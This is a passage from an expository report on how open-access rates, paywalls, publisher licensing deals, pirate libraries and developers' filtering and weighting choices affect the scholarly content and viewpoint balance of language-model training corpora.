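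Preprints could shift the balance even without any difference between camps. Hook found that most repository copies predate peer review. If referees make authors tone down their claims, these free copies of paywalled papers will contain bolder claims than the published versions. Journals that accept almost anything for a fee might have a similar effect, by making weak or fringe papers free to read. Monsarrat and Vergnes give one mild reason for doubt, at least in medicine. They found that the share of statistically significant results rose over the 25 years they studied, but that the growth of open access did not affect the rise. However, their finding covers open publishing as a whole, so a few hundred bad journals would hardly change it.

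### The range of work that papers cite

Ibrahim and colleagues used OpenAlex records of more than 250 million articles to test the broader claim that people who cannot get past paywalls draw on a narrower range of ideas. On average, 61% of the references in papers from countries in the Global South were to paywalled articles, compared with 66% for the Global North. In their survey, more than a third of respondents in each region said paywalls had led them to narrow a literature review.

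To measure the range of knowledge behind a paper, the researchers trained a model that represents articles as points in space, with similarly worded articles close together. For each reference list, they found the central point of the cited articles and calculated how much the articles' distances from it varied, which they called knowledge breadth. They then sorted papers into twenty groups by the share of their references that were paywalled. Breadth tended to rise with that share, was greatest among papers with 92 to 96% paywalled references, and fell somewhat above 96%.

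This finding is about topics. Two economists who reach opposite conclusions about minimum wages use nearly the same vocabulary, so the model would place their papers close together. A reference list drawn entirely from one side could therefore score the same as a balanced one, and a list that covered wages, trade and housing from a single school's point of view could score higher than either. The comparison also concerns the citing papers, so it does not show what the open and paywalled papers on their lists argue.

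The correlation also doesn't show that access broadens anyone's reading. Scholars at wealthy universities may have both more subscriptions and more collaborators in other fields, and some subjects need a wider range of sources than others. The other results are mixed. Papers with more paywalled references received more citations but were less disruptive, meaning they drew less attention away from earlier work. They also cited less novel combinations of journals, though this result was less consistent.

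Even if paywalls narrow what a scholar cites, the result would not carry over easily to a training corpus. A scholar who cannot open an article may leave its topic out of a list of forty references, but a corpus of millions of open papers will probably include something on that topic from at least one camp.

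## What scholarly text training corpora contain

A gap between two camps' open-access rates affects what a model learns only if the gap survives the making of a corpus. Developers decide where to collect papers, which ones to discard and how often to repeat the rest. If papers are of similar length and every paywalled one stays out, a group's representation ratio is the product of three factors:

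R = (open rate / average open rate) × (survival rate / average survival rate) × (repeats / average repeats)

The survival rate is the share of a group's open papers that the developer finds and keeps. Repeats are the number of times a surviving paper appears in the training mix. Only the first factor measures open access, and it ranges from about 0.85 to 1.3 for the broad fields in Herb's count of 2024 publications. In publicly described corpora, the survival rate and repeats factors are often much further from 1.

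### Collections that came in bulk

*The Pile*, an early public corpus from the open research group EleutherAI, drew on 22 sources, most of them in English (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). PubMed Central supplied 14.4% of the text, arXiv 9.0%, biomedical abstracts 3.1% and PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, 0.4%. None of the sources specialised in economics, sociology or history. The legal source was American court opinions (6.1%), so a model trained on the Pile would have learned more law from judges than from legal scholars.

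The number of papers can explain the differences among PubMed Central, arXiv and PhilPapers, but the weights cannot, because the team repeated each source twice. Dividing each source's size by its average document length gives about 3.1 million articles from PubMed Central, 1.3 million from arXiv and 34,000 from PhilPapers. arXiv offered the source files of its whole collection for bulk download, and PubMed Central provided articles in a structured format that converts easily to plain text. For PhilPapers, the team had to collect a list of links, fetch each publication separately, and drop those that authors had removed or that software could not read.

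Biomedicine also benefited from the American deposit rule of 2008, which Gao and colleagues mention. A historian's article in a diamond open-access journal was just as free to read, but it could enter the Pile only through general web text. The team took that text from 22 of the 3,679 portions it had divided Common Crawl into (0.6%) and from pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts.

The weights raised the combined share of papers and abstracts from 20% of the collected text to 27% of the training mix. The team considered academic text the best in quality. It used papers and abstracts twice, as it did many other sources, but used some of the largest sources, including general web text and code, only once.

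The biomedical abstracts came from 15.5 million papers whose full text was not in the PubMed Central collection, five times the number of papers included in full. Many were presumably behind paywalls. Since authors usually state their conclusion in the abstract, the Pile could contain a paywalled paper's conclusion without the evidence and reasoning for it.

### Full text from one catalogue

A corpus built from a few large archives will mostly contain the fields that use those archives. The Allen Institute for AI, which later made the Olmo models, used a broader source, Semantic Scholar, its search engine for papers from publishers, archives and the open web. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting corpus of 81.1 million English-language papers.

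The institute had PDFs for 28.9 million of these papers but released the full text of only 8.1 million, or 28%. A paper qualified if it came from arXiv, PubMed Central's open subset or an archive of computational linguistics, or if Unpaywall listed a free copy. For the other 20.8 million, the institute released at most the bibliography from the PDF. This is the clearest case of open access determining what a scholarly corpus contains, since the institute already had these papers and withheld their text only because of their access status.

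Lo and colleagues also filtered by language. After removing records with no title, no author or almost no text, they had about 96.3 million left, and they discarded 15.2 million of those (16%) because English was not the main language. They included publishers' abstracts for 73.4 million papers, whether or not the full text was open, so many paywalled papers are present as abstracts, as they are in the Pile.

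The institute later made peS2o, a cleaned version of this collection for training language models. Its filters remove papers that are very short, have faulty metadata, contain many scanning errors or are not in English.

### Papers with an open licence

The Common Pile includes a subset of peS2o limited to full-text papers that are openly licensed or in the public domain. The main part of this subset holds 6.25 million papers, 97% of them under CC BY. Semantic Scholar's software gave each paper one or more of 23 field labels, about 1.5 on average, so the shares for all 23 fields add up to more than 100%. The table shows eleven of these fields, with counts from *The Common Pile v0.1*.

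| Field label | Papers | Share of papers with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2,435,244 | 38.9% |
| Biology | 1,518,478 | 24.3% |
| Computer science | 462,320 | 7.4% |
| Physics | 413,461 | 6.6% |
| Psychology | 364,441 | 5.8% |
| Economics | 185,716 | 3.0% |
| Sociology | 137,257 | 2.2% |
| Mathematics | 135,676 | 2.2% |
| History | 36,848 | 0.6% |
| Law | 30,888 | 0.5% |
| Philosophy | 27,518 | 0.4% |

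There are 66 medical papers for every history paper. Physicians publish far more papers than historians do, so this ratio alone does not show that history is under-represented. Measuring exactly how well history is represented would require counting the whole literature under the same 23 labels. *The Common Pile v0.1* gives no such count, and OpenAlex sorts works into different categories.

The labels give a rough upper limit on R for the social sciences and humanities together. Twelve of the labels belong to these fields, and they appear 1.42 million times on the Common Pile's papers. If no paper had more than one of them, they would cover 22.6% of the papers, and any overlap lowers that share. Herb counts 29% of publications as social sciences, which in OpenAlex include the humanities, so R would be at most about 0.8. With STM's figure of 10%, the limit would be 2.3. Herb's broader baseline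 is probably closer to the truth, but on these numbers even the direction of the skew is uncertain.

The licence rule had a much larger effect on arXiv. The team could take the full text of only 321,336 of its more than 2.4 million papers, or about 13%, although anyone can read the rest for free. Mathematicians, who post heavily on arXiv, had the highest open-access rate in the French figures. Yet the Common Pile's selection from peS2o has slightly fewer papers labelled mathematics than sociology. The corpus includes the abstracts of all arXiv papers because arXiv places them in the public domain.

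### How the Common Pile's makers weighted it

To set the mixing weights, the team trained a separate small model on each large source, tested it on general knowledge and reasoning questions, and then chose the weights by hand. They repeated peS2o and the arXiv papers six times but used PubMed Central only once. In the final mix, peS2o supplied 27.4% of the tokens, PubMed Central 3.7% and arXiv papers 2.9%.

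The team had 7.5 times as much text from PubMed Central as from arXiv, partly because of licences, but hand-set weights reduced that ratio to 1.3. Medicine was still well represented through peS2o, although an article found only in the PubMed Central collection counted a sixth as much as one from peS2o.

The team dropped PubMed Central and raised the share of open-access books from 1.8% to 16% for a short last training stage of 37.5 billion tokens. This probably gave more weight to the work of historians and philosophers, who publish much of it as books.

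The Common Pile's test results give developers a reason to include papers and a reason to limit them. Among small models trained the same way on different corpora, the one trained on the Common Pile matched or beat the one trained on a leading web corpus in two tests of academic knowledge, but did clearly worse in several tests of common sense.

Common Corpus, another collection of openly licensed text, is about the same size as the Common Pile but covers more languages and so contains far less English. In the same comparison it averaged 37.6 points to the Common Pile's 40.8, but all seven tests were in English. A developer who chooses corpora by such scores will prefer the English one, even if Brazilian or Indonesian scholars have made most of their work free.

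The makers of Common Corpus used licence data from OpenAlex, which the Common Pile team considered too unreliable. An open paper can therefore appear in only one of the two corpora because the teams disagree about whether to trust OpenAlex's record of its licence.

### What Dolma 3 kept

For Dolma 3, the training corpus for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute replaced peS2o with PDFs from its own crawl. The crawl respected paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which site owners list what crawlers should not access. The table shows the cuts described by Ettinger and colleagues, grouped by cause.

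| Stage | PDFs left | Share removed | Main reasons for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 238 million | Unknown | Paywalls, robots.txt, no link to the file |
| First filters and text extraction | 160 million | 33% | Not in English, spam, failed conversion |
| Near-duplicates | 156 million | 2.3% | Same text as another PDF |
| Personal data | 148 million | 4.9% | Private documents, such as bank statements |
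| Last filters | 108 million | 27% | Too many tables or numbers, remaining foreign text |

Open access affects only the first row, and nobody can tell how many papers the crawler missed at that stage. The later filters removed 130 million files, 55% of what the crawler had collected, and would have removed them even if every journal were free.

The final mix contains 805 billion tokens from these PDFs, but many of the files are not research papers. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), which describes the method used to set Dolma 3's weights, breaks the PDFs down by topic. About 138 billion tokens fall under "Education and Jobs", 43 billion under "Crime and Law" and 7 billion under "Art and Design". The first category presumably includes many course handbooks and school reports. The categories were designed for web pages, and none corresponds to economics or philosophy, so they are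 of little use for computing a discipline's R.

Long documents also account for a disproportionate share of the text. The 4.5 million collected PDFs that exceed 32,000 tokens are about 4% of the files but contain 380 billion tokens, or 39% of the text. Most are probably theses, books and long reports. In France, mathematics theses are far more often open than those in law or literature, so the gap between these fields could be considerably wider when measured in tokens instead of papers.

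### When sites turn crawlers away

An open-access journal can let everyone read its articles and still use robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay out. A crawler that obeys the request collects none of the copies on that journal's site. *The Common Pile v0.1* cites evidence that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. The institute's PDF crawl continued until December 2024, so it ran partly under the new restrictions.

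A corpus may still include a paper's repository copy when the publisher blocks crawlers, but some of these copies, especially those on preprint servers, are manuscripts from before peer review. If large publishers block crawlers and repositories do not, a corpus could contain a larger share of unrefereed versions than a human reader would find. Small university journals could also be left out if their servers struggle with heavy traffic and their editors block all crawlers. However, a robots.txt file cannot physically stop a crawler, and a developer who ignores it will end up with a different selection of papers.

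Blocking crawlers does not remove text from old copies of the web. The Common Pile includes text from Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013, and the arXiv papers in Dolma 3 come from an older dataset that ends in April 2023. If a journal began blocking crawlers in 2023, its earlier articles could stay in corpora for years while its newer ones never entered. In a dispute where opinion has recently shifted, this would favour the older view.

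### Filters on language and quality

Language filters can cancel any advantage from open access. Indonesia has the highest open-access rate of any large producer of research, but in an English-only corpus, articles in Indonesian have a survival rate, and therefore an R, of about zero.

The restriction had practical reasons. Gao and colleagues found that the software they used to extract text from web pages worked worse on languages other than English and could not handle Chinese or Japanese. They left a multilingual version for later.

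Quality filters are harder to assess. A quality classifier scores a page by how closely it resembles examples the developer considers good. For the Pile's Common Crawl text, those examples were pages that Reddit users had upvoted. For Dolma 3's web pages, Ettinger and colleagues used chatbot conversations, instructions paired with model answers, and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Within each topic, they discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeated the top 5% up to seven times.

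These scores did not apply to the PDFs, but many open-access journals also publish articles as web pages. An economist's plain question-and-answer explanation of a finding might score higher than a philosopher's dense prose for specialists. If plain writing is more common on one side of a dispute, the classifier would favour that side even without any rule about opinions. No published test of the Olmo classifier compares its scores for opposing sides of a dispute, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

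### Weights fitted to test scores

Dolma 3's mixing weights come from the more formal procedure outlined earlier, which relies on many tiny models trained on different mixtures. Chen and colleagues divide the data into groups, such as 24 web topics, and score each model on 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering. The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode the correct answer, so a lower score means that the model found the answer less surprising. For each task i, they fit this formula to the results:

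predicted score on task i = c_i + exp(A_i1 × p_1 + A_i2 × p_2 + … + A_im × p_m)

Here p_j is the weight of topic j, and the procedure estimates the constants c_i and A_ij from the tiny models. A_ij is negative if more text on topic j improves the score on task i. Software then searches for the weights with the best predicted average over all tasks, subject to a limit on repetition:

p_j ≤ k × N_j / T

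N_j is the number of tokens available on topic j, T is the length of the training run, and k is the number of times the developer is willing to repeat a text. Chen and colleagues mostly set k to 4. They also add a penalty that keeps the weights fairly close to the proportions of the collected text.

Open access affects this calculation through N_j. In a training run of 6 trillion tokens with k at 4, the 6.8 billion tokens of PDFs on art and design can have a weight of at most 0.46%. If the weight based on test scores is below that limit, releasing thousands more art-history papers would hardly change the topic's share, apart from the penalty's small effect. If it is above the limit, every newly opened paper raises the share. More open access therefore increases a subject's weight mainly when text on that subject improves test scores and little of it is free.

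The tests favoured science and technology. For web pages, Ettinger and colleagues report that the fitted mixture improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte but made 13 of 54 tasks slightly worse. The final mix of all sources contained 55% as many tokens of general web text as the team had collected, and 83% as many tokens from academic PDFs. Web pages about mathematics appeared 4.5 times on average.

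The contents of the corpus depended on which tests the team chose. When the team optimised separately for question answering, mathematics and programming, the procedure produced three different mixtures, each of which gave better results on its own target than the final compromise. None of the three types of task measures whether a model describes a scholarly dispute fairly, so the procedure cannot adjust the mixture for that.

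The topic labels are imprecise. Dolma 3's topic classifier found only 57% of the history and geography pages in a test set of web pages. This figure is approximate because software also assigned the reference labels. A developer who doubled the weight of pages labeled history and geography would therefore miss a large share of the pages on those subjects.

### Separating access from the developers' choices

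Developers' choices affect the balance between fields more than open access does. Differences in open access make a health-science paper about 1.2 times as likely to be available as a social-science one. The Common Pile weights one scholarly collection six times as heavily as another, and a language filter can remove a whole national literature. Even if every paper were free, a corpus built by the same methods would still give science and software a larger share than they had in the collected text, and it would include very little writing in Portuguese.

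By contrast, filters and weights treat two camps within one field much the same. Economists who disagree about minimum wages mostly write in English and use similar tables, and their papers receive the same topic label, so the second and third factors in the formula for R are nearly the same for both camps. In the earlier example, the minority view supplied 57% of the open papers, and doubling or halving the weight of economics would not change that share.

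Developers' choices are therefore the more likely cause of a skew in topics. But if papers from one side of a dispute are more openly accessible than papers from the other, that difference could directly skew the viewpoints in the corpora. No one knows whether this happens in any real dispute, because the corpora's makers sorted papers by source, licence and topic, not by viewpoint.

The filters would no longer cancel each other out if the camps differed in format, language or location. In the dispute over why poorer people have worse health, physicians often publish in journals that PubMed Central archives, and sociologists seldom do. In the Common Pile, a physician's article might count once and a sociologist's six times, which would more than reverse the physicians' small advantage in access. The developer's methods would cause this skew in viewpoints, although someone who looked only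 at the finished corpus might blame paywalls.

### Reweighting as a remedy

Weights can also correct a distorted balance. In the minimum-wage example, the open set has 180 papers for view A and 240 for view B. Using each A paper twice gives 360 against 240, which restores the literature's ratio of 60 to 40. In general, a developer would weight each camp's papers by the inverse of that camp's open-access rate.

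Repeating a camp's open papers in training can only partly make up for its paywalled ones. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text did almost no harm. If A's open rate were 10% and B's 60%, A's papers would need six passes for each pass over B's to balance the two camps. Repetition can't help a camp that publishes nothing openly, and it adds no new content, so an argument that appears only in A's paywalled papers would still be missing.

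Classification is the larger obstacle to correcting the balance of viewpoints. Developers already have software that labels papers by field, but they would need to label the positions papers take, and on many questions scholars would dispute those labels. Developers would also have to choose a target balance. They could match the proportions in the literature, but a popular position can be wrong, so they might prefer to weight papers by the strength of their evidence.

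Reweighting by field is easier. In *SHARE*, Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026) went as far as training models only on text relevant to the social sciences and humanities. They took papers from peS2o and from CORE, a British-run service that gathers open papers from over 14,500 repositories. They kept papers with any of the twelve field labels used in the Common Pile estimate above, and added encyclopedia articles and old books. In their own test on texts from these disciplines, the models performed nearly as well as a general-purpose model trained on 100 times as many tokens.

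That result suggests that developers can improve coverage of the humanities largely with free text. The team plans to train its larger model on 630 billion tokens by going through the collection twice, which implies that the collection holds about 315 billion tokens. A smaller part of the collection came from agreements with publishers and authors, including Open Humanities Press.

Choosing papers by field does not change the balance within each field. Gonçalves and colleagues call their reliance on English a critical limitation. They also expect the models to assign low probability to countries, themes and scholars that their disciplines have traditionally ignored. They plan to use this in an interface that, instead of generating text, colours the improbable words in a scholar's draft so that the scholar can consider why the model gave them low probability. The interface could make an imbalance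 in the corpus easier to notice, but it would not remove it.

### What remains unknown

The amount of scholarship in a training corpus is hard to establish, even when the corpus is fully public. Web pages make up 76% of Dolma 3's mix, and some of them are journal articles, abstracts or blog posts by researchers. Audits of web text mostly count other things. Chen and colleagues, for example, count tokens by topic in DCLM, a large filtered web corpus. Politics is the biggest topic they list, with 611 billion tokens. Science, mathematics and technology have 427 billion, and history and geography have 161 billion. On a politically contested question, a model may therefore absorb far more from news and commentary than from scholarly papers.

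Automated counts of openly licensed web text can be far too high. The Common Pile team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with an open Creative Commons notice, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. Only 537 applied the licence to all of their text. On many of the others, the licence might cover only a photograph.

Outsiders lack nearly all the information needed to calculate R for closed models. Anthropic's public summary names types of sources but not the scholarly share of any of them. A company may have left out arXiv papers without a permissive licence or included them all, and it may have kept or discarded papers in Chinese. Its weights are private, as are most details of any licensed or pirated papers it holds. Outsiders therefore don't know the survival rate or the number of repeats for any field, or how far paywalled text has replaced what the crawlers missed.

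The developer of Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, has not released its training corpus, but *The Common Pile v0.1* puts the corpus at 36 trillion tokens. The Allen Institute's pool of academic PDFs, at 972 billion tokens, would make up 2.7% of that if used once and about 11% if used four times. A developer who trains at this scale and wants a larger share of scholarship has to repeat the free papers more often or find others.

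## How the full text of paywalled work enters training

Fully open corpora leave out paywalled text, but companies that build commercial models have obtained it in other ways. Company accounts and court records show that they have paid publishers for it, copied it from pirate libraries, and bought printed books and scanned them. The effect on the balance between viewpoints depends on which paywalled papers get into the training data.

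### Licences from publishers

One of the first large deals became public in May 2024. Pooley (2024), in *Large Language Publishing*, reports that Microsoft agreed to pay the British publisher Taylor & Francis an initial $10 million, with recurring payments through 2027. By July, Taylor & Francis's parent company, Informa, put licensing revenue for 2024 at more than $75 million. The American publisher Wiley made agreements reportedly worth $45 million with two unnamed technology companies. Neither publisher seems to have told its authors, many of whom complained when they found out.

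Wiley's income from AI has grown since then. In the *FQ4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Matthew Kissner, put it at $49 million for the latest financial year, up from $23 million two years earlier. Four developers of large language models buy Wiley's text for training, and most of them are repeat customers. Some of the $49 million does not come from training, since Wiley also sells drug companies and others a continuing supply of articles for their own AI tools.

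Income from AI licensing is irregular. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025) puts Wiley's AI income at $29 million for one quarter, more than half of its AI income for that whole year. Hershberger's *Fewer AI Licenses Drive Wiley to a Soft Quarter* (2026) reports $14 million for the same quarter of 2026.

Taylor & Francis has had a sharper drop. Its revenue grew by 11.9% in the first half of 2025, but by only 3 to 4% excluding data licences (Informa, 2025). Informa's managers described a "reasonably predictable drumbeat" of such agreements, then in their third year. But Informa's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026) record no new one-off data contracts between January and June, although the company was still exploring licences with AI firms. Developers that have bought a back catalogue may see no reason to pay for it again, or developers may have decided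 they can manage without one.

Informa announced in October 2026 that it would separate Taylor & Francis from the rest of the group. The new owners would then decide who may train on the publisher's 2,700 journals and 200,000 books. Some attendees at that month's Frankfurt Book Fair speculated that a large technology company would buy Taylor & Francis, but Clarke & Esposito called this unlikely in *Separation* (2026).

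Other publishers have followed. Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI* lists existing or planned deals by Sage, Oxford University Press and De Gruyter Brill. Logue (2026), in *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker*, counts more than 90 disclosed deals, though these cover all kinds of professional information. The true number is probably higher. Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs* quotes Roger Schonfeld of the research organisation Ithaka S+R, who helped start a similar list and suspects that several academic deals remain secret.

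Even for the public deals, outsiders seldom know which journals and years the buyer received. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* found no standard terms. It was unclear, for example, how a correction or retraction would reach a model already trained on the paper, or whether authors could opt out.

The way publishers ask for consent could affect which viewpoints models absorb. According to the Boston College librarians, some publishers signed on behalf of all their contributors, while others let each author opt in. Scholars who distrust AI companies are presumably less likely to agree. If so, a licensed collection built on individual consent would underrepresent their work, including their views on questions such as whether training on copyrighted text is fair.

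Some recent deals may add nothing to training. In October 2026 six publishers agreed to share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish start-up that will pay publishers and authors each time a paper is used. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) describes this as access for AI agents, which would look papers up while they work.

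### Pirate libraries

Library Genesis, or LibGen, offers free pirated copies of books and papers. In March 2025 *The Atlantic* counted more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers in it. Many of the books are academic too. If the papers averaged 9,000 tokens each, as the Allen Institute's academic PDFs do, they would come to about 730 billion tokens, three quarters the size of the institute's whole pool. The two collections must overlap, though, because LibGen also holds papers that are free elsewhere.

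American courts have established that at least two developers downloaded from such libraries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen and two million from Pirate Library Mirror. It had also downloaded nearly 200,000 from Books3, a pirated collection that researchers have since used to study how exposure affects recall. The company kept these files in a permanent library and trained models on selections from it.

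Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

The settlement covers far fewer works than Anthropic downloaded. Many of the files were duplicates, journal articles do not qualify, and books qualify only if they were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Publishers outside the United States often don't register their books, so a small foreign press whose monographs were in the pirated collection could receive nothing.

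Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. To train its Llama models, Meta had downloaded books from LibGen and Anna's Archive, which combines several pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training because the thirteen authors who sued had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. The decision bound only those authors, and Chhabria suggested that others with better evidence could win.

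The law was still unsettled in late 2026. Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026) reports a *Publishers Weekly* count of at least 15 lawsuits by authors against AI companies and about ten by publishers.

Both rulings are about books, and neither judge determined how many journal articles the companies took or used. The best-known evidence on articles is indirect. Decker, the Birmingham professor, says that at least half of her articles appear in the pirated collection that Meta drew on, and that a colleague found about 50 books and articles there. This shows that the papers were available to Meta, but a developer can download a collection and train on only part of it, as Anthropic did.

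Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, which Alsup ruled was fair use. A developer can therefore lawfully obtain the text of a historian's monograph for the price of a second-hand copy, without a licence or an open-access edition. This route is most useful for fields that publish in books.

### How to test a model for paywalled text

When a developer does not disclose its corpus, researchers can look for traces of particular texts in the model's answers. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tried this in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* with 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical manuals and sells most of their text but offers some as free samples.

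DE-COP is a membership test, which checks whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works as a multiple-choice quiz. The researchers take a passage from a book and have software write three paraphrases of it. They then ask the model which of the four versions is the original, and repeat the question with the options reordered in case the model tends to pick a certain position. A model that guesses will be right 25% of the time. One trained on the book should do better, because its training data included the exact wording.

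A high score alone proves little, since some authors' prose is easier to tell from a paraphrase than others'. The researchers therefore compared books published before the end of a model's training data with books published afterwards, which the model could not have seen. They summarised the comparison with a number called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve):

AUROC = (pairs in which the earlier book scores higher + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs of one earlier and one later book)

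An AUROC of 0.5 means the test separates the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means every earlier book outscored every later one. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.82 on paywalled passages, so for a randomly chosen pair of one earlier and one later book, its recognition score would be higher for the earlier one about 82% of the time. The test cannot establish what share of the books was in the training data.

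The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored only 0.56 on the same kind of text, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.54. GPT-4o Mini's training data ended at the same time as GPT-4o's, so if the earlier books were just easier, for instance because technical writing had changed since, it should also have scored higher on them. But smaller models memorize less of their training data, so GPT-4o Mini could have been trained on the same books and still scored poorly.

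The main weakness is that only five of the books came out after the training data ended. Each appears in a fifth of the pairs, so a single unusual book could move the AUROC by as much as 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.60 to 0.96, which excludes chance but is compatible with anything from slight to nearly perfect separation. Parts of two of the five books were available earlier. If GPT-4o had learned from those parts, the true difference would be larger than the measured one.

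GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the free samples better than the paywalled text, which suggested that OpenAI had come to rely more on paywalled text over time. But in the revised version of the paper, Rosenblat and colleagues treat the gap between free and paywalled passages as descriptive only. All 34 books were in LibGen, which makes it a plausible source, but readers also copy passages from programming manuals into forums and code repositories, where a crawler would find them.

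Tim O'Reilly, one of the authors, founded the company that publishes the books. He had already proposed a "participatory content economy" in which AI companies would share revenue with the people whose text they use. His company's ownership of the books gave the researchers the lawful access to paywalled text that they needed for the test, but it also gives him an interest in the result.

The study tested no journal articles, and its finding does not carry over to them directly. An article yields far fewer passages than a book, so its score would be noisier. A free manuscript often has nearly the same wording as the paywalled version, so a model that recognised a sentence might have learned it from either. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing only sentences that authors changed after depositing the manuscript. Journals would suit the method better than books in one respect, because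 thousands of articles appear every day and a researcher could easily find more than five that a model had never seen.

### How the extra text changes the balance

If a camp has N papers on a disputed question, a share o of them is open, and a developer obtains a share q of the rest, then the corpus contains

N × [o + (1 − o) × q]

of its papers. In the minimum-wage example, view A has 600 papers (30% open) and view B has 400 (60% open), which is 40% of the literature. The table shows how view B's share of the corpus changes with the paywalled papers that a developer adds.

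| Paywalled papers added | A papers | B papers | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 240 | 57% |
| 80% of both sides', from a pirate library | 516 | 368 | 42% |
| Half of A's, through a licence | 390 | 240 | 38% |
| Half of B's, through a licence | 180 | 320 | 64% |

If a developer copies an entire pirate library, the balance of views in the training data nearly matches that of the literature, because the library includes papers from both sides. A licence covers only the publishers who signed it, so it can reverse the skew or make it worse. In this example, view A becomes over-represented once the licence covers more than 43% of that view's paywalled papers.

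Licensing may affect what models learn about heterodox economics. Taylor & Francis owns the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics*, one of the heterodox journals criticised for keeping their papers scarce, while the American Economic Association itself publishes the *American Economic Review*, a leading mainstream journal. If Microsoft's licence includes Taylor & Francis's economics journals, its models could learn from heterodox articles that no crawler could reach, while another company's models would learn about the same school mainly from working papers. The list of licensed titles is private, so nobody outside the two companies can check whether it includes these journals.

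The open-access gap can therefore affect models differently. It fully affects a model that a university team trains only on CC BY papers. A company with several licences may have more paywalled work from large publishers than free work from small journals, especially if its crawler misses those journals.

### Publishers without a deal

Large publishers are easier to deal with because one contract covers thousands of journals. Learned societies can benefit by publishing through one of them, and Wiley has more than 600 society partners. Wiley also runs Nexus, which sells AI licences for other publishers. According to Kissner, Nexus represents 41 publishers, with nearly 100,000 books and some journals and videos, and brought in $19 million in the year. Collective schemes, such as the one Pooley says the Copyright Clearance Center is building, could bring in more small publishers by collecting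 fees on their behalf.

A society that publishes its own journal and belongs to no such licensing scheme is in a weaker position, because a developer gains little from negotiating over 40 articles a year. If the articles are in Polish or Portuguese, a company that filters its corpus for English has no reason to buy them. A crawler could at least collect the text of an Indonesian open-access journal if the developer wanted it. The full text of a small subscription journal with no repository copies can reach a model only through piracy or an individual agreement.

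One sign of demand for work in other languages is that Redpine's six suppliers include Wanfang, a Chinese database. OpenAlex lacks most of Wanfang's philosophy and economics journals. Chinese developers may also have licences, unnoticed abroad, from Chinese publishers. If so, the scholarly camps missing from an American model could be well represented in a Chinese one.

### Whether licence income threatens open access

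Pooley predicted that licensing would change how publishers behave. A publisher can sell paywalled papers as training data because developers cannot simply download them, whereas a CC BY paper is free to everyone. Each paper that a publisher opens leaves it with less to sell to AI companies. According to Pooley, publishers were already changing their licences and terms to forbid commercial AI training by anyone but themselves, and they could also "pull back from OA altogether". The earlier version of the essay, Rogue Scholar's *Large Language Publishing*, quotes a similar view from the publishing consultant Joseph Esposito, who wrote that technology companies had co-opted the open-access movement and that publishers needed more copyright protection.

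If Pooley is right, the skew would grow over time, because the papers leaving open access would come from publishers with something to sell. So far, publishers' accounts are evidence against this. Wiley's $49 million is only about 3% of its sales, which are just under $400 million a quarter. Informa reported strong growth from its investment in open research in the same half-year that Taylor & Francis signed no new one-off data contracts. A publisher that stopped offering open access would lose the APCs and struggle to keep authors whose funders require open access.

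Publishers are more likely to retreat quietly, by keeping papers free to read but steering authors towards non-commercial (NC) licences. Pooley points out that standard open-access agreements tend to grant publishers broad rights, so a publisher may claim that only it can license such a paper for commercial use. Readers would notice no change, and open-access statistics would not fall. But developers who take only CC BY papers would lose the text, while those who pay the publisher would have it.

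Supporters of open access reply that paywalls do not protect anyone's work from AI. Open Access Tracking Project's *AI and Open Access* (2026) summarises a German poster that calls the belief in such protection a misconception and argues that openness gives scholars more visibility and control. Court records support the point about paywalls, and so do the licences under which publishers have sold the work of authors who never agreed to it. An author who avoids open access to stay out of training may lose human readers and still have their work used.

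This is a better answer to worried authors than to Pooley. Publishers can use a paywall to make developers pay even if it doesn't keep papers out of training, as long as copying without permission carries a legal risk. If courts decide that developers may train on any text they can lawfully access, the price of a licence should fall towards the price of a subscription, which would weaken the incentive Pooley describes.

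Several proposals would change the terms on which developers get the text. Decker suggests that open licences could require any AI tool trained on open papers to be able to cite its sources. Like other licence terms, this condition would have no force where the law lets developers use the text without permission.

Another proposal is to put AI-readable licences into the contracts that libraries sign with publishers. These would state, in a form software can process, whether an AI system may search, summarise or train on each journal's articles. A contract generally binds those who sign it even where copyright law would allow the use. Universities could then train their own models on the paywalled journals they already pay for, and a small scholarly society could adopt standard terms instead of negotiating with each developer. But publishers would probably charge extra for training rights,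 and the universities able to afford them would mostly be those that already subscribe to the most journals. The terms also would not bind a company that has no contract with the library.

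## How open texts restate paywalled findings

A model can learn what a paywalled paper found even if its developer never obtains the paper. Suppose an economist with a university subscription reads a paywalled article on minimum wages, then writes in an open article that the paywalled one found no job losses. Any crawler can collect that sentence. Hook calls this human mining, by analogy with the text and data mining that software does. If it happens often enough, Wingfield and Wingfield are at least partly wrong to expect AI systems to miss what is behind paywalls.

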